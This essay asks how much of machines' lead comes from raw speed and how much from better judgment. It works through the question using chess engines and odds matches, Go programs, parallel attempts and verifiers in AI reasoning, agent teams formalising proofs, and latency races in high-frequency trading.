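In a slow game of chess, the position stays the same while a player thinks. In that time, the chess program Stockfish can examine tens of millions of positions a second on a good desktop computer, while a grandmaster considers perhaps a hundred before choosing a move. Stockfish's rating is about 3,700 Elo, more than 800 points above the human record of 2,882, according to the online essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*. The essay also argues that Stockfish does not understand every position better than every human, so it may win partly by calculating more rather than knowing more.

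Most of the machine's lead in chess might be speed if calculation counts as execution bandwidth, but if it counts as judgment, chess is one of the clearest cases of a machine choosing better than any person.

### How a program chooses a move

A traditional chess program begins by listing its legal moves, of which there are about 30 in a typical position. For each one it lists the opponent's possible replies, then its own answers to those replies, and so on. The number of lines grows quickly, reaching about 810,000 after two moves by each side. Since the program can't follow them all to the end of the game, it stops at some depth and applies an *evaluation function*, which scores a position by estimating who is winning and by how much.

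The program then works backwards, assuming each side will choose its best move. Suppose move A allows two replies, leading to positions worth +3 and −1 to the program. The opponent will pick the reply that leads to −1, so A is worth −1. If the replies to move B lead to +0.5 and +1, B is worth +0.5 and the program prefers it. If the first reply to move C leads to −2, the program can save work by skipping the other replies, because C is already worse than B.

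Chess players call looking ahead "calculation", and programmers call it "search". DeepMind's AlphaZero and the open-source program Leela Chess Zero, which builds on it, search selectively. Their neural networks pick out promising moves and estimate the chance of winning, and Monte Carlo tree search mostly explores the moves that look best so far. In a January 2025 match, Leela looked at only 20,000 positions per move, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025).

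A program's strength depends on how many positions it examines, which ones, and how well it evaluates them. A faster processor directly increases only the number of positions examined.

### Two ways to classify calculation

One argument for treating calculation as speed is that a person could do it too, given enough time. Grandmasters also follow lines of moves and judge where they lead, but much more slowly. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* notes that experts can make sense of most of AlphaZero's moves, and that many of the rare baffling ones become clear once an expert has played out a few variations. However, recognising a good move after seeing it is much easier than finding it. The argument also needs some limit on time, because without one every machine advantage would count as speed.

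The argument for treating fast calculation as judgment is that the machine makes better moves than the human when both see the whole board, have the same time and make one move per turn. An awkward consequence of this view is that a faster processor would improve a program's judgment without anyone teaching it anything new about chess.

Experiments can show how much of a program's strength depends on calculation during the game and whether anything else can replace that calculation, but they can't refute a definition of judgment.

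### A grandmaster-level player that does not look ahead

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chess program that uses no explicit search. The researchers took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds each, which produced 15.3 billion scores. They then trained transformers, the kind of neural network used in language models, to predict those scores. The largest network scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without calculating the opponent's possible replies.

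The program reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 against humans in Lichess blitz, where each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. It could not have done this by memorising positions, because almost every game soon reaches one that was not in its training data.

The network trained by Ruoss and colleagues plays without searching, but its strength still depends on search because it learned from Stockfish's evaluations. Stockfish produced those by searching, which took the equivalent of about 24 years of computing without parallel processing. The result matters for classifying calculation because it shows that one program can learn to do without search much of what another does by searching. If we call the network's choices judgment, it seems arbitrary to call the same choices speed when Stockfish makes them.

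The 2,895 figure warrants caution. Against other programs, the network's rating was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap: humans tend to resign lost positions while programs make the network finish the game, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The network also had some help from Stockfish during play. When its top five moves all looked more than 99% likely to win, it could keep switching between winning plans instead of carrying one out, so Stockfish checked the position and picked one of the moves.

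The Leela developers have challenged the result on other grounds. They found that their own networks played better than similarly sized ones from Ruoss and colleagues, while using less computation. Ruoss and colleagues accept this, but point out that, unlike the Leela project, they were not aiming for strong chess.

Their tournament between programs also measured what a small amount of search adds:

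| Program | Elo with no search | Elo with 400 search steps per move | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 | 478 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 | 440 |

The figures without search are for the networks that estimate the chance of winning, which did better than the ones that suggest moves. A gain of 440 points means that Leela without search would score about 7% against Leela with it. A search of 400 steps is tiny by computer standards, but it brought Leela within 77 points of Stockfish 16, which had 1.5 seconds per move. Choosing positions well can therefore make up for examining far fewer of them.

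### Old computers and old programs

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 specialised chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) estimated how well a modern program would play on older computers. He simulated 10,000 matches with Stockfish 8, limiting the number of positions it could search, and then matched those limits to the speeds of old processors. The program's rating fell from about 3,400 Elo to about 3,000 on the kind of home computer available in 1997. On a 100-megahertz processor from 1994, it was about 2,850, which was Kasparov's level.

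By the time computing power had fallen by a factor of about 1,500, the program had lost its entire lead over Kasparov, or around 52 rating points for each halving. Even then, it was probably examining a few thousand positions a second, so it used vastly more calculation than Kasparov to play equally well.

The slow machine benefited from modern computing in another way, because programmers had developed Stockfish 8 on fast computers. Regan, in *The New Chess World Champion*, describes how the grandmaster Larry Kaufman greatly strengthened an earlier program, Rybka, by using field tests to tune its evaluation function. As with the searchless network, reducing calculation during a game does not remove the benefits of calculation done beforehand.

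In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) first matched Stockfish against Rebel 6, a 1990s program, on a modern computer. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which showed that Rebel was worse but not by how much. Hippke then compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish and found that the older one needed 32 times as much computing to match the newer one.

Over those eight years, good home computers became about eight times faster, from 10 million to 78 million positions a second. Giving the old version eight times the computing added 189 points. The gap between the versions was 379 points on a rating list covering many programs, or 631 in Stockfish's tests against itself. Faster hardware therefore accounted for 30% to 50% of the improvement, and better software for the rest. Hippke tested only very fast games, of 30 seconds or less. Better software includes better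 ways of choosing which lines to search as well as better evaluation of positions.

Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, estimated in the early 1980s that doubling a program's computing adds about 100 rating points. Regan gives an older estimate of 50 and a later one, from the mid-2010s, of about 30. Hippke's two experiments imply averages of 52 and 63. Diminishing returns would help explain these differences. The program Houdini 3 gained 303 points when it went from searching 2,000 positions a move to 4,000, but only 79 when it went from about 2 million to 4 million.

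Draws are part of the reason the curve flattens. More than half of top-level games are drawn, and a program cannot gain much from seeing further if its opponent can still hold the position. Regan points out that if a human rated 2,800 could draw just one game in 50 against a program and lost the rest, the program's rating could not exceed 3,600. The curve may therefore flatten because the score cannot rise any further, even though the program's analysis is still improving.

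### What extra time does for people

Some of the best evidence on human time pressure comes from games in which Leela starts without a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports an event in which strong players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed. In 31 games without a rook, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, for a performance rating of 2,321. In blitz games with the same handicap against grandmasters from the world's top 50, its performance rating was 2,909.

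Leela played fast in both cases, so the difference of nearly 600 points mostly measures how much better people play when they have time to think. The usual estimate of that improvement is about 500 points. Many of the Jerusalem players were young and probably better than their ratings, which would exaggerate the difference. Against titled players alone, Leela performed at 2,417, which reduces the difference to about 490.

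In a 60-move game, the slow players would have two hours each and the blitz players five minutes. That is a 24-fold difference, or between four and five doublings, so people gained roughly 110 to 130 points per doubling, considerably more than strong programs gain. If that rate held, a world-class grandmaster could catch up with Stockfish by thinking for roughly 150 to 350 hours per game.

A human player's gains from extra time almost certainly would not continue at the same rate. People get tired and lose track of long variations, and extra time presumably helps them less and less, as it does programs. Ratings from games between programs also don't translate exactly into human ones. Nobody seems to have given an unaided grandmaster weeks for a game against a program that moves in a second, so we can't say how much of the machine's lead a human could recover with more time.

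People disagree even about how much a few more minutes help. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost 14–2 to Leela when it started without a knight and he had three minutes plus two seconds a move. In *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, Kaufman suggested that ten minutes plus five seconds a move would have made the match about even. Someone objected that this implied a gain of 338 rating points. The objection seems reasonable, because the Jerusalem comparison suggests that tripling the time is worth closer to 170 to 200 points.

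Correspondence chess gives players about five days a move, but it also lets them use chess programs. A contributor to the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating* counted 126 draws and no decisive games in the world championship that began in 2022. The 2024 candidates' tournament had 136 draws and one decisive game, which was decided by a move outside the program's top five suggestions. The contributor concluded that humans no longer add anything competitive in correspondence chess, although another insisted that grandmasters with programs still beat each other. The results fit the first view better. They also suggest that neither player can win from the normal starting position if both calculate enough, so any remaining headroom has to show up in some other way.

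### Starting without a piece

One way to measure headroom is to find how large a handicap the stronger side can give before it loses its lead. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, an Astral Codex Ten essay that uses chess to estimate a ceiling for prediction, reports that a one-pawn handicap was enough to restore the human lead when machines first overtook people. By 2026, the handicap needed had risen to 2.4 pawns. The essay gives no source for that figure, but it can be checked roughly against recent matches.

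A knight at the start of the game is worth about three pawns on Kaufman's scale, and a rook about four. Leela Chess Zero estimates that in a slow game, an engine starting without a knight would be an even match for a grandmaster rated about 2,600, and one starting without a rook for a player rated about 2,400. The best humans are rated around 2,800, so a fair handicap for them should be somewhat less than a knight. Blass, in *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat top humans?*, guesses that it lies between two pawns and a knight, and expects people to do better in a rematch after learning from the games. A figure of 2.4 pawns is therefore plausible for slow games.

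The fair handicap is much larger in fast ones:

| Opponent | Leela's handicap | Human's time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | Knight | 60 minutes + 30 seconds a move | Benjamin won 4.5–3.5 |
| Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | Leela won 8.5–0.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, mid-2025 | Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | Queen for a knight | 3 minutes + 1 second | Xiong won 20–14 |

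Kaufman reported the results against Benjamin and Caruana in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), and the Nakamura result in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). In the most recent challenge, Leela gave up its queen for one of the opponent's knights. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) offered $300 to the first eligible player with a winning score. Only Xiong managed it, after losing more than he won on the first day, and several other grandmasters did not come close.

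Benjamin's match against Leela comes closest here to testing human judgment with extra time. Leela took between one and one and a half seconds a move, while Benjamin had about 90 seconds on average in a 60-move game. Benjamin, a grandmaster, had an extra knight and at least 60 times as long to think, and he won by a single point. He was rated 2,473, well below the world's best, so the match shows that Leela has a large advantage over a strong grandmaster rather than over the strongest human.

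Some of Leela's improvement at handicap chess came from better judgment. In March 2024, using a regular network, it won two games, lost six and drew two against the grandmaster David Navara. By December, the developers had trained a network specifically for handicap games, and Leela won six, lost one and drew seven against Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's. The Leela Chess Zero project credits the new network for the improvement.

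However, a handicap measures both how well the program plays and how well it exploits human mistakes. When Leela is behind, it avoids trading pieces and keeps the position complicated, which gives the human more chances to go wrong. A contributor to the thread on Nakamura's match described this as playing the trickiest move instead of the strongest, and doubted that it would work as well against other programs. Kaufman disagreed, saying that avoiding even trades is the right strategy for the weaker side against any opponent. Both explanations are probably partly right.

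Regan estimated headroom another way, using Rybka to grade moves by players of different ratings and then extrapolating to a player who made no mistakes. This gave a maximum rating of about 3,570. Regan also mentions a separate argument, based on diminishing returns, for a maximum of 4,000 to 4,500. These estimates are too far apart to establish what fraction of chess's headroom machines have already used.

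### The evidence from Go

Go has more levels of skill between a beginner and a champion than chess does. Regan cites a measure from a 1990 book by László Mérő that counts these levels in steps, with the stronger player expected to score 75% at each step. Chess has 11 steps and Go has 25. When Regan was writing, in the mid-2010s, the best humans could still beat Go programs. At the rate computers had improved at chess, humans would have stayed ahead in Go for another 99 years, but Regan warned that better algorithms could break the trend. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, in large part because its neural networks could evaluate Go positions.

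AlphaGo Zero still needed search to reach its full strength. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested its network with and without search. The network alone had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion Fan Hui. With search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. The version that beat Lee Sedol had a rating of 3,739, so without search the 2017 network probably played at the level of a strong professional but was not superhuman. These ratings come largely from games between programs, which can exaggerate differences, and later networks have improved.

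In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and two co-authors used a superhuman program to assess more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves rose significantly after superhuman Go programs appeared. Some of the improvement may have been memorised openings. But since professionals had not suddenly started to calculate faster, at least part of the machines' lead must have been knowledge that people could learn and use at human speed.

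### How much of the lead survives without calculation?

In slow chess, a machine that cannot search at all would probably have no advantage over the best humans. The searchless network's rating of 2,895 was for blitz. In the queen-for-knight challenge, players with Lichess blitz ratings of about 2,860 had ordinary ratings of around 2,600, so the network was about as good as a strong grandmaster playing blitz. Given two hours, that grandmaster would play 500 to 600 points better, but the network would not improve, so in a slow game it would be about equal to someone rated 2,000 to 2,100, well below grandmaster level. This conversion between rating systems is rough, and a better network would do better, but the gap to the best humans is large.

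A small search changes the result completely. Examining 20,000 to 30,000 positions a move, Leela almost drew a slow match against a grandmaster while playing without one of its knights. Stockfish on a fast desktop examines that many in less than a thousandth of a second. So a machine can do without nearly all the calculation that modern hardware allows and still be far ahead of people, if it chooses well which positions to examine.

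It is less clear how well programs play when they search only as many positions as a human does, perhaps a hundred. A commenter on the prediction market *Will a large language model beat a super grandmaster playing chess* quotes a research abstract describing a program that reached grandmaster level while searching about as much as a human grandmaster. Grandmaster level is still below that of the world champion, so on this evidence machines' lead over the very best players may come from calculating more than they can in the time available.

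Fast calculation is best classed as judgment when the question is who chooses better moves with the same time on the clock, but forecasters should track it separately from what the program has learned. The machine's lead in chess comes from more than speed. The 2021 version of Stockfish matched the 2013 version with 1/32 of the computation, which its programmers could not have achieved just by making it calculate faster.

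## When can many parallel attempts replace better judgment?

When a system can make several attempts at a task at once and keep whichever one works, running more copies can make up for poor judgment on each attempt. Many tasks allow this, but chess does not, because a player makes one move per turn and cannot take it back.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If a system succeeds on 2% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

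When *p* is small, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds depends almost entirely on *p* multiplied by *k*. A better system with *p* = 0.04 needs only about 50 attempts to reach 87%, so doubling the number of attempts helps about as much as doubling the chance that each one succeeds. But better judgment can far more than double that chance. If understanding a problem properly raises the chance of solving it from one in a million to one in a hundred, a system without that understanding needs about 10,000 times as many attempts to do as well.

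The formula holds only if the attempts do not all fail for the same reason and something can pick out the one that succeeded.

### Problems that stay unsolved

Some problems are harder than others, so *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, applies the formula to each problem separately and then averages. Researchers often call this average *coverage*. It is the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. Three imaginary sets of problems show how much the mix matters:

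| Attempts | Every problem has a 2% chance | 60% of problems have a 2% chance, the rest none | 10% of problems have a 20% chance, the rest none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 11% | 9% |
| 100 | 87% | 52% | 10% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 60% | 10% |

If 40% of the problems are beyond a system's ability, no number of attempts will get it past 60%. A forecaster can also learn very little from a single-attempt score about what more copies would achieve. Suppose a system has a 2% chance of solving each problem in one set, while in another set it has a 20% chance on a tenth of the problems and no chance on the rest. It would score about 2% on either set with one attempt per problem, but a hundred independent attempts at each problem would solve about 87% of the first set and 10% of the second.

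Training can raise the single-attempt score while lowering coverage, because the model becomes more reliable on some problems but no longer solves others at all. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* therefore recommends reporting the whole curve, from one attempt to 256.

Coverage tends to keep rising for a long time as attempts are added, but more and more slowly. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which coverage grew roughly as a power law in mathematics, coding and formal proofs. Early attempts solve the easier problems, and the remaining ones need many more attempts each.

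A curve of the share of problems solved against the number of attempts can't show where the ceiling is. A problem that the system solves once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, and it then looks the same as an impossible one. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly notes that success rates on hard benchmarks can be too small to estimate well. Adding a different model may help more than adding copies of the same one, but only if the two models fail on different problems.

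### Choosing among the attempts

A *verifier* is a reliable way to check whether an attempt succeeded that takes little effort, such as a proof checker or a working test. Searching for software flaws suits repeated attempts partly because a working attack shows that the flaw is real. Without a verifier, the system needs judgment to choose well among its own answers.

One common way to choose among attempts is to take a vote. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains why voting stops helping while coverage keeps rising. Coverage needs only one correct answer, but a vote returns the most common answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other answers otherwise. With hundreds of attempts, the right answer will almost certainly be among them, but the vote will nearly always pick the common wrong answer, so voting does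 worse than a single attempt.

A system can produce a correct answer much more often than it selects one. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) tested small language models on geometry problems. On its harder test set, going from 8 attempts to 16 raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, from 60.3% to 68.9%. But the answers the system selected, with help from a trained checker, were right 37.9% of the time with 8 attempts and 38.0% with 16. Some of that coverage may be luck, since it counts correct final answers even when the reasoning is wrong.

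*ScaleDiag* (2026) found the same pattern in a task where models locate the right point to click on a screen. Picking the best of eight guesses with hindsight would have raised accuracy by 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points, depending on the model. An automatic method that picked the guess closest to all the others changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 points. When a model's first guess was wrong, correct guesses were often a small minority, so the most central guess was usually wrong too. The models in both studies are far smaller than the best current ones, which may well be better at recognising their own correct answers.

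An imperfect checker also limits the gains from repeated attempts. Suppose a test accepts every correct program but also 1% of incorrect ones, and the model writes a correct program 2% of the time. Out of 10,000 attempts, the test will accept about 200 correct programs and 98 incorrect ones. Only about two thirds of the accepted programs are correct, and more attempts don't raise that share. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, such false acceptances capped accuracy in earlier experiments on code, and the best number of attempts was often small.

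Combining several weak checkers can narrow the gap between generating right answers and recognizing them, as *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) proposes. It does this by improving the system's judgment.

### Where people overtake the machine

The time allowed for a task limits the number of attempts. In METR's 2024 study RE-Bench, agents outperformed human experts with two hours, but the experts did better with a total of 32 hours across separate attempts. The agents could divide the 32 hours into many short attempts, but the experts still gained more from the added time.

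The point at which people overtake agents seems to have moved since then. People overtook agents within 24 hours on PaperBench, but on TasteVal the best model was still ahead with a limit of 120 hours. However, TasteVal compares only experiment design, so it doesn't measure research engineering as a whole. Nobody appears to have rerun RE-Bench with late-2026 models and human experts at two, eight and 32 hours, which would be the most direct way to find where people now overtake agents.

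The 2025 Putnam exam, a famously hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, shows why both sides need the extra time. Latent Space's *Scaling Past Informal AI* (2026) reports that an AI system from the startup Axiom Math solved 8 of the 12 problems within the time limit and all 12 with more time. Eight complete solutions are worth 80 of the 120 points, while the top students scored 110. The system therefore scored below the best students under exam conditions and above them only with extra time, and nobody knows what the students would have scored with the same extension.

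### Teams of agents on known proofs

Mathematics has an unusually good verifier in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Formalisation, which means rewriting a human proof in this form, takes an enormous amount of work because people leave out steps that seem obvious to them. According to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, earlier projects such as checking Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture needed teams of volunteers to fill in the details.

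In August 2026, dozens of copies of Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, a job mathematicians had expected to take years. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and Anthropic reports that the agents followed a simplified version of it, writing 13 million lines of Lean and using about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

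The run produced about six billion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models write. One agent writing 100 tokens a second nonstop would have needed almost two years to produce that many. This suggests that using parallel copies saved a lot of time, although Anthropic did not test a single agent with the same budget.

Formalisation suits parallel work because agents can divide it into small statements and check each one separately. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and an agent has a 50% chance of getting each step right. The chance of getting them all right in one go is practically zero. But if Lean checks each step and the agent retries only the ones that fail, it needs an average of two attempts per step, or about 2,000 in total. Because Wiles had already found a proof, the agents could also be fairly sure that the main steps could be proved.

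The agents still needed judgment. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is useful to prove, and when an agent keeps failing to prove a statement, Lean can't show it that the statement is false. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone worked on it, which caught several false ones early. On the fourth day, Claude noticed that a lemma another agent had expected to take days relied on a theorem that was expected to take months, and it looked for a shortcut. People occasionally suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem.

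Axiom's formalisation of the classification of finite simple groups was larger, and people were more involved. The theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which describe symmetry. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines of Lean (*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, 2026). They gave the agents an initial blueprint, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues have published with the finished proof in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

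This project also involved some new mathematics, including a result in group theory. The team resolved 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. One was a problem with the argument for a major theorem, which the team proved by another route. But people came up with the overall plan of the proof, and the agents mostly carried it out.

Programming can work in a similar way when there is a clear test of success. In Carlini's experiment, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000, and the compiler could build the Linux operating system's kernel. Programmers have been writing compilers for decades, so this too was a familiar kind of job.

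### When more agents stop helping

Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed. The agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. Work from those attempts made up only about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate.

The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of which theorems depend on which. An agent could use the graph to choose its next task, and search the existing theorems for something to reuse. A shared record like this saves a lot of communication. If every agent has to keep up with every other, a team of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to manage, which is 6 pairs for 4 agents and 780 for 40. With a shared record, each agent only has to keep up with the record.

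*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations on six benchmarks, giving both the same total reasoning budget. Teams with a hybrid structure needed 6.2 times as many rounds of reasoning and response as a single agent. In teams of more than three or four agents, each agent had too little of that budget left to reason well.

That limit probably does not apply to much larger projects. The budget in those experiments averaged 4,800 tokens per trial, so each agent in a team of four had about 1,200 for both its work and its communication. The Fermat run used more than a million times as many tokens in total. The study's formula also explained only about 37% of the variation in data it had not been fitted to, so it is a weak guide to how a new team will perform.

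Other studies have found that gains can level off or reverse as teams grow. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) lists three explanations from this research: agents produce redundant work, they are too similar to one another, and coordinating them takes more work. However, *MonoScale* (2026) found that going from 10 agents to 20 raised accuracy on a set of very hard multiple-choice questions from 19.9% to 23.4%. The ten extra agents all ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some of the improvement may have come from adding a capable model rather than more agents. According to the paper, its method would probably have problems with hundreds or thousands of agents, because the program that assigns the work could no longer fit all their descriptions into its context.

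Copies that never communicate avoid coordination overhead, but each one must start from scratch and repeat work others have already done. This may be why one long run usually beat several short ones on Infrathon, the benchmark for optimising AI infrastructure.

Some work also has to happen in order. If a tenth of a project can't be divided, 40 agents can finish it at most about eight times as fast as one agent, and no number of agents can finish it more than ten times as fast. A proof with many independent branches therefore gains more from extra agents than one in which each step depends on the last.

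### Finding a new idea

The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem had an existing proof to follow, while the AI systems that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 had to find a new one.

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each of *n* variables makes a certain kind of logical formula true. Trying every combination takes up to 2^*n* steps. Better methods can reduce this to 2^(*cn*) for some *c* below 1, but under the hypothesis, *c* could never fall below some fixed value above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*, which makes the hypothesis false.

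Anthropic's model independently found a similar result. Anthropic's paper, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), reports that the model discovered the core algorithm with 14 million output tokens and no human input. The Fermat project used more than 400 times as many. At 100 tokens a second, one agent could write 14 million tokens in about 39 hours, so this discovery did not require many agents working in parallel.

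It might still have required a lot of search. Fourteen million tokens is roughly ten million words, enough for a model to try and abandon many ideas within a single attempt. As with calculation in chess, it is hard to say how much of this thinking replaced judgment and how much was judgment. Anthropic also doesn't report how many runs failed, so nobody can estimate the chance that one attempt would succeed. Two companies' models found similar results at about the same time, which suggests that the success was not extraordinary luck, although both may have built on the same earlier research.

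Lean can check a new proof once someone has written it, but it cannot identify which idea to try next. Still, Anthropic reports that Claude seems to use partial Lean proofs to test its hypotheses while working on new problems, so a verifier can also improve the search. Without a verifier, repeated attempts create a lot of work for human experts. In February 2026, OpenAI ran a model on ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the answers were hard to verify without expert review. With a hundred attempts at each problem, those experts would have had a thousand long arguments to read.

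By the summer, OpenAI had solved ten problems for less than $2,000 each. No one had made progress on the main result for any of them in at least a decade. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

OpenAI's next release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on October 6, announced a much larger collection of results and did give an approximate total for the problems attempted. The model had been given about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Fortnow (2026) counted 372 solved, or about 9%, in *Open No More*. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

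Some of the problems must be far harder for the model than others, so 25 prompts per problem are very unlikely to solve about nine tenths of the list, as they would if each new prompt had the same 9% chance of solving any problem. OpenAI could show how much repetition helps by running the model again on the roughly 3,600 problems it failed to solve and publishing how many it solves on each pass. If the second and third passes solved hundreds more, extra copies would be a good substitute for better judgment in research mathematics, but if they solved only a handful, most of the remaining problems would have to wait for a better model.

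## How much of machines' advantage in trading is being first, and how much is choosing better?

Trading in most major financial markets is now almost entirely electronic. Some programs respond to a price change within millionths of a second, while others decide once a week which shares to hold. In the fastest kind of trading, almost all the machines' lead over people comes from speed. When a position lasts for days or weeks, reacting quickly matters much less, and there is surprisingly little evidence that machines choose better than people.

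### The race for a stale price

Suppose a share trades at £10.00 on two exchanges, and a burst of buying on the first raises its price to £10.03. On the second exchange, a firm that had offered to sell at £10.00 has not yet withdrawn its offer, which is now a *stale quote*. The first buyer to reach it pays £10.00 for a share worth about £10.03. Several firms race to buy while the firm that made the offer tries to cancel it, and the exchange handles their messages one at a time. Profiting from stale quotes is called *latency arbitrage*. It also happens between different assets whose prices move together, so a jump in the price of S&P 500 futures in Chicago sets off races around the world.

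Every firm in the race knows what to do, so choosing well barely matters. Even if all the firms had identical equipment and saw the price change at the same moment, one firm's message would still be first in the queue, and that firm would make the money.

Researchers used to have trouble measuring these races because ordinary market data leave out failed orders. They couldn't see which firms had tried to buy at the stale price and arrived too late. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill, 2021) instead uses all the messages between trading firms and the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to buy or sell and cancellations that came too late. When some firms succeed and others fail to act on the same quote at almost the same moment, the messages show who won, who lost and by how much. The paper estimates the value of winning by comparing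 the price in the race with the market price shortly afterwards.

Aquilina and colleagues' data cover every share in the FTSE 350 index for nine weeks in autumn 2015. The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Races made up about 22% of trading volume, or 44% under the broadest definition, which allowed up to 3 milliseconds between attempts. The average race was worth only about £2, but the researchers estimate that races are worth roughly $5 billion a year across share markets worldwide.

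A human reaction time of about 250 milliseconds is at least 25,000 times the usual winning margin, so even a trader with perfect judgment would lose practically every race. Judgment still matters a little, since about a fifth of races were unprofitable when measured by the price one second later, and a firm that could avoid those would do better. Luck also matters, because in about 4% of races the winning message reached the exchange slightly after the first loser's but was processed first because of small random delays in the exchange's computers.

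One proposed reform is to collect orders over a short interval and fill them together in an auction, so that arriving a few microseconds sooner makes no difference. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending races to trade first would reduce investors' cost of liquidity, roughly what they pay to trade immediately, by 17%. The reform would also test how much of machines' advantage across an entire market comes from speed, since firms would keep their software and lose only the value of their extra speed.

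### Being faster than other machines

With people out of these races, the firms compete with each other. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) studied 16 high-frequency trading firms in 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014. It measured latency by how quickly a firm could trade again after someone accepted one of its waiting offers. Over the five years, the fastest firm's latency fell from about 62 microseconds to about 10.

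A firm's revenue depended more on its speed rank than on its absolute speed. After adjusting for some differences in strategy and risk, firms outside the five fastest earned about 10,900 Swedish kronor a day in these stocks. Being in the top five added about 15,500 kronor, and being the fastest added another 24,600, so the fastest firm earned nearly five times as much as the slower ones. But it did not earn reliably more per krona traded. The fastest firms made more money by catching more opportunities, with no sign that they picked better ones.

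A correlation between speed and revenue could be misleading, because firms that spend heavily on speed may also hire better programmers. Baron and colleagues therefore studied two upgrades, in March 2011 and September 2012, in which the Stockholm exchange offered faster connections to firms that kept their computers next to its own (colocation). They compared each firm's results before and after the upgrade, which removes the effect of lasting advantages such as better staff. They also compared firms that moved up the speed ranking with firms that moved down, which removes the effect of market-wide changes. Revenue rose more at the firms that moved up, but the difference in revenue per krona traded was not statistically significant.

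This is stronger evidence than the correlation, but only three firms moved up and four moved down. Firms also chose whether to upgrade, and a firm that bought a faster connection might have improved its trading strategies at the same time. Baron and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

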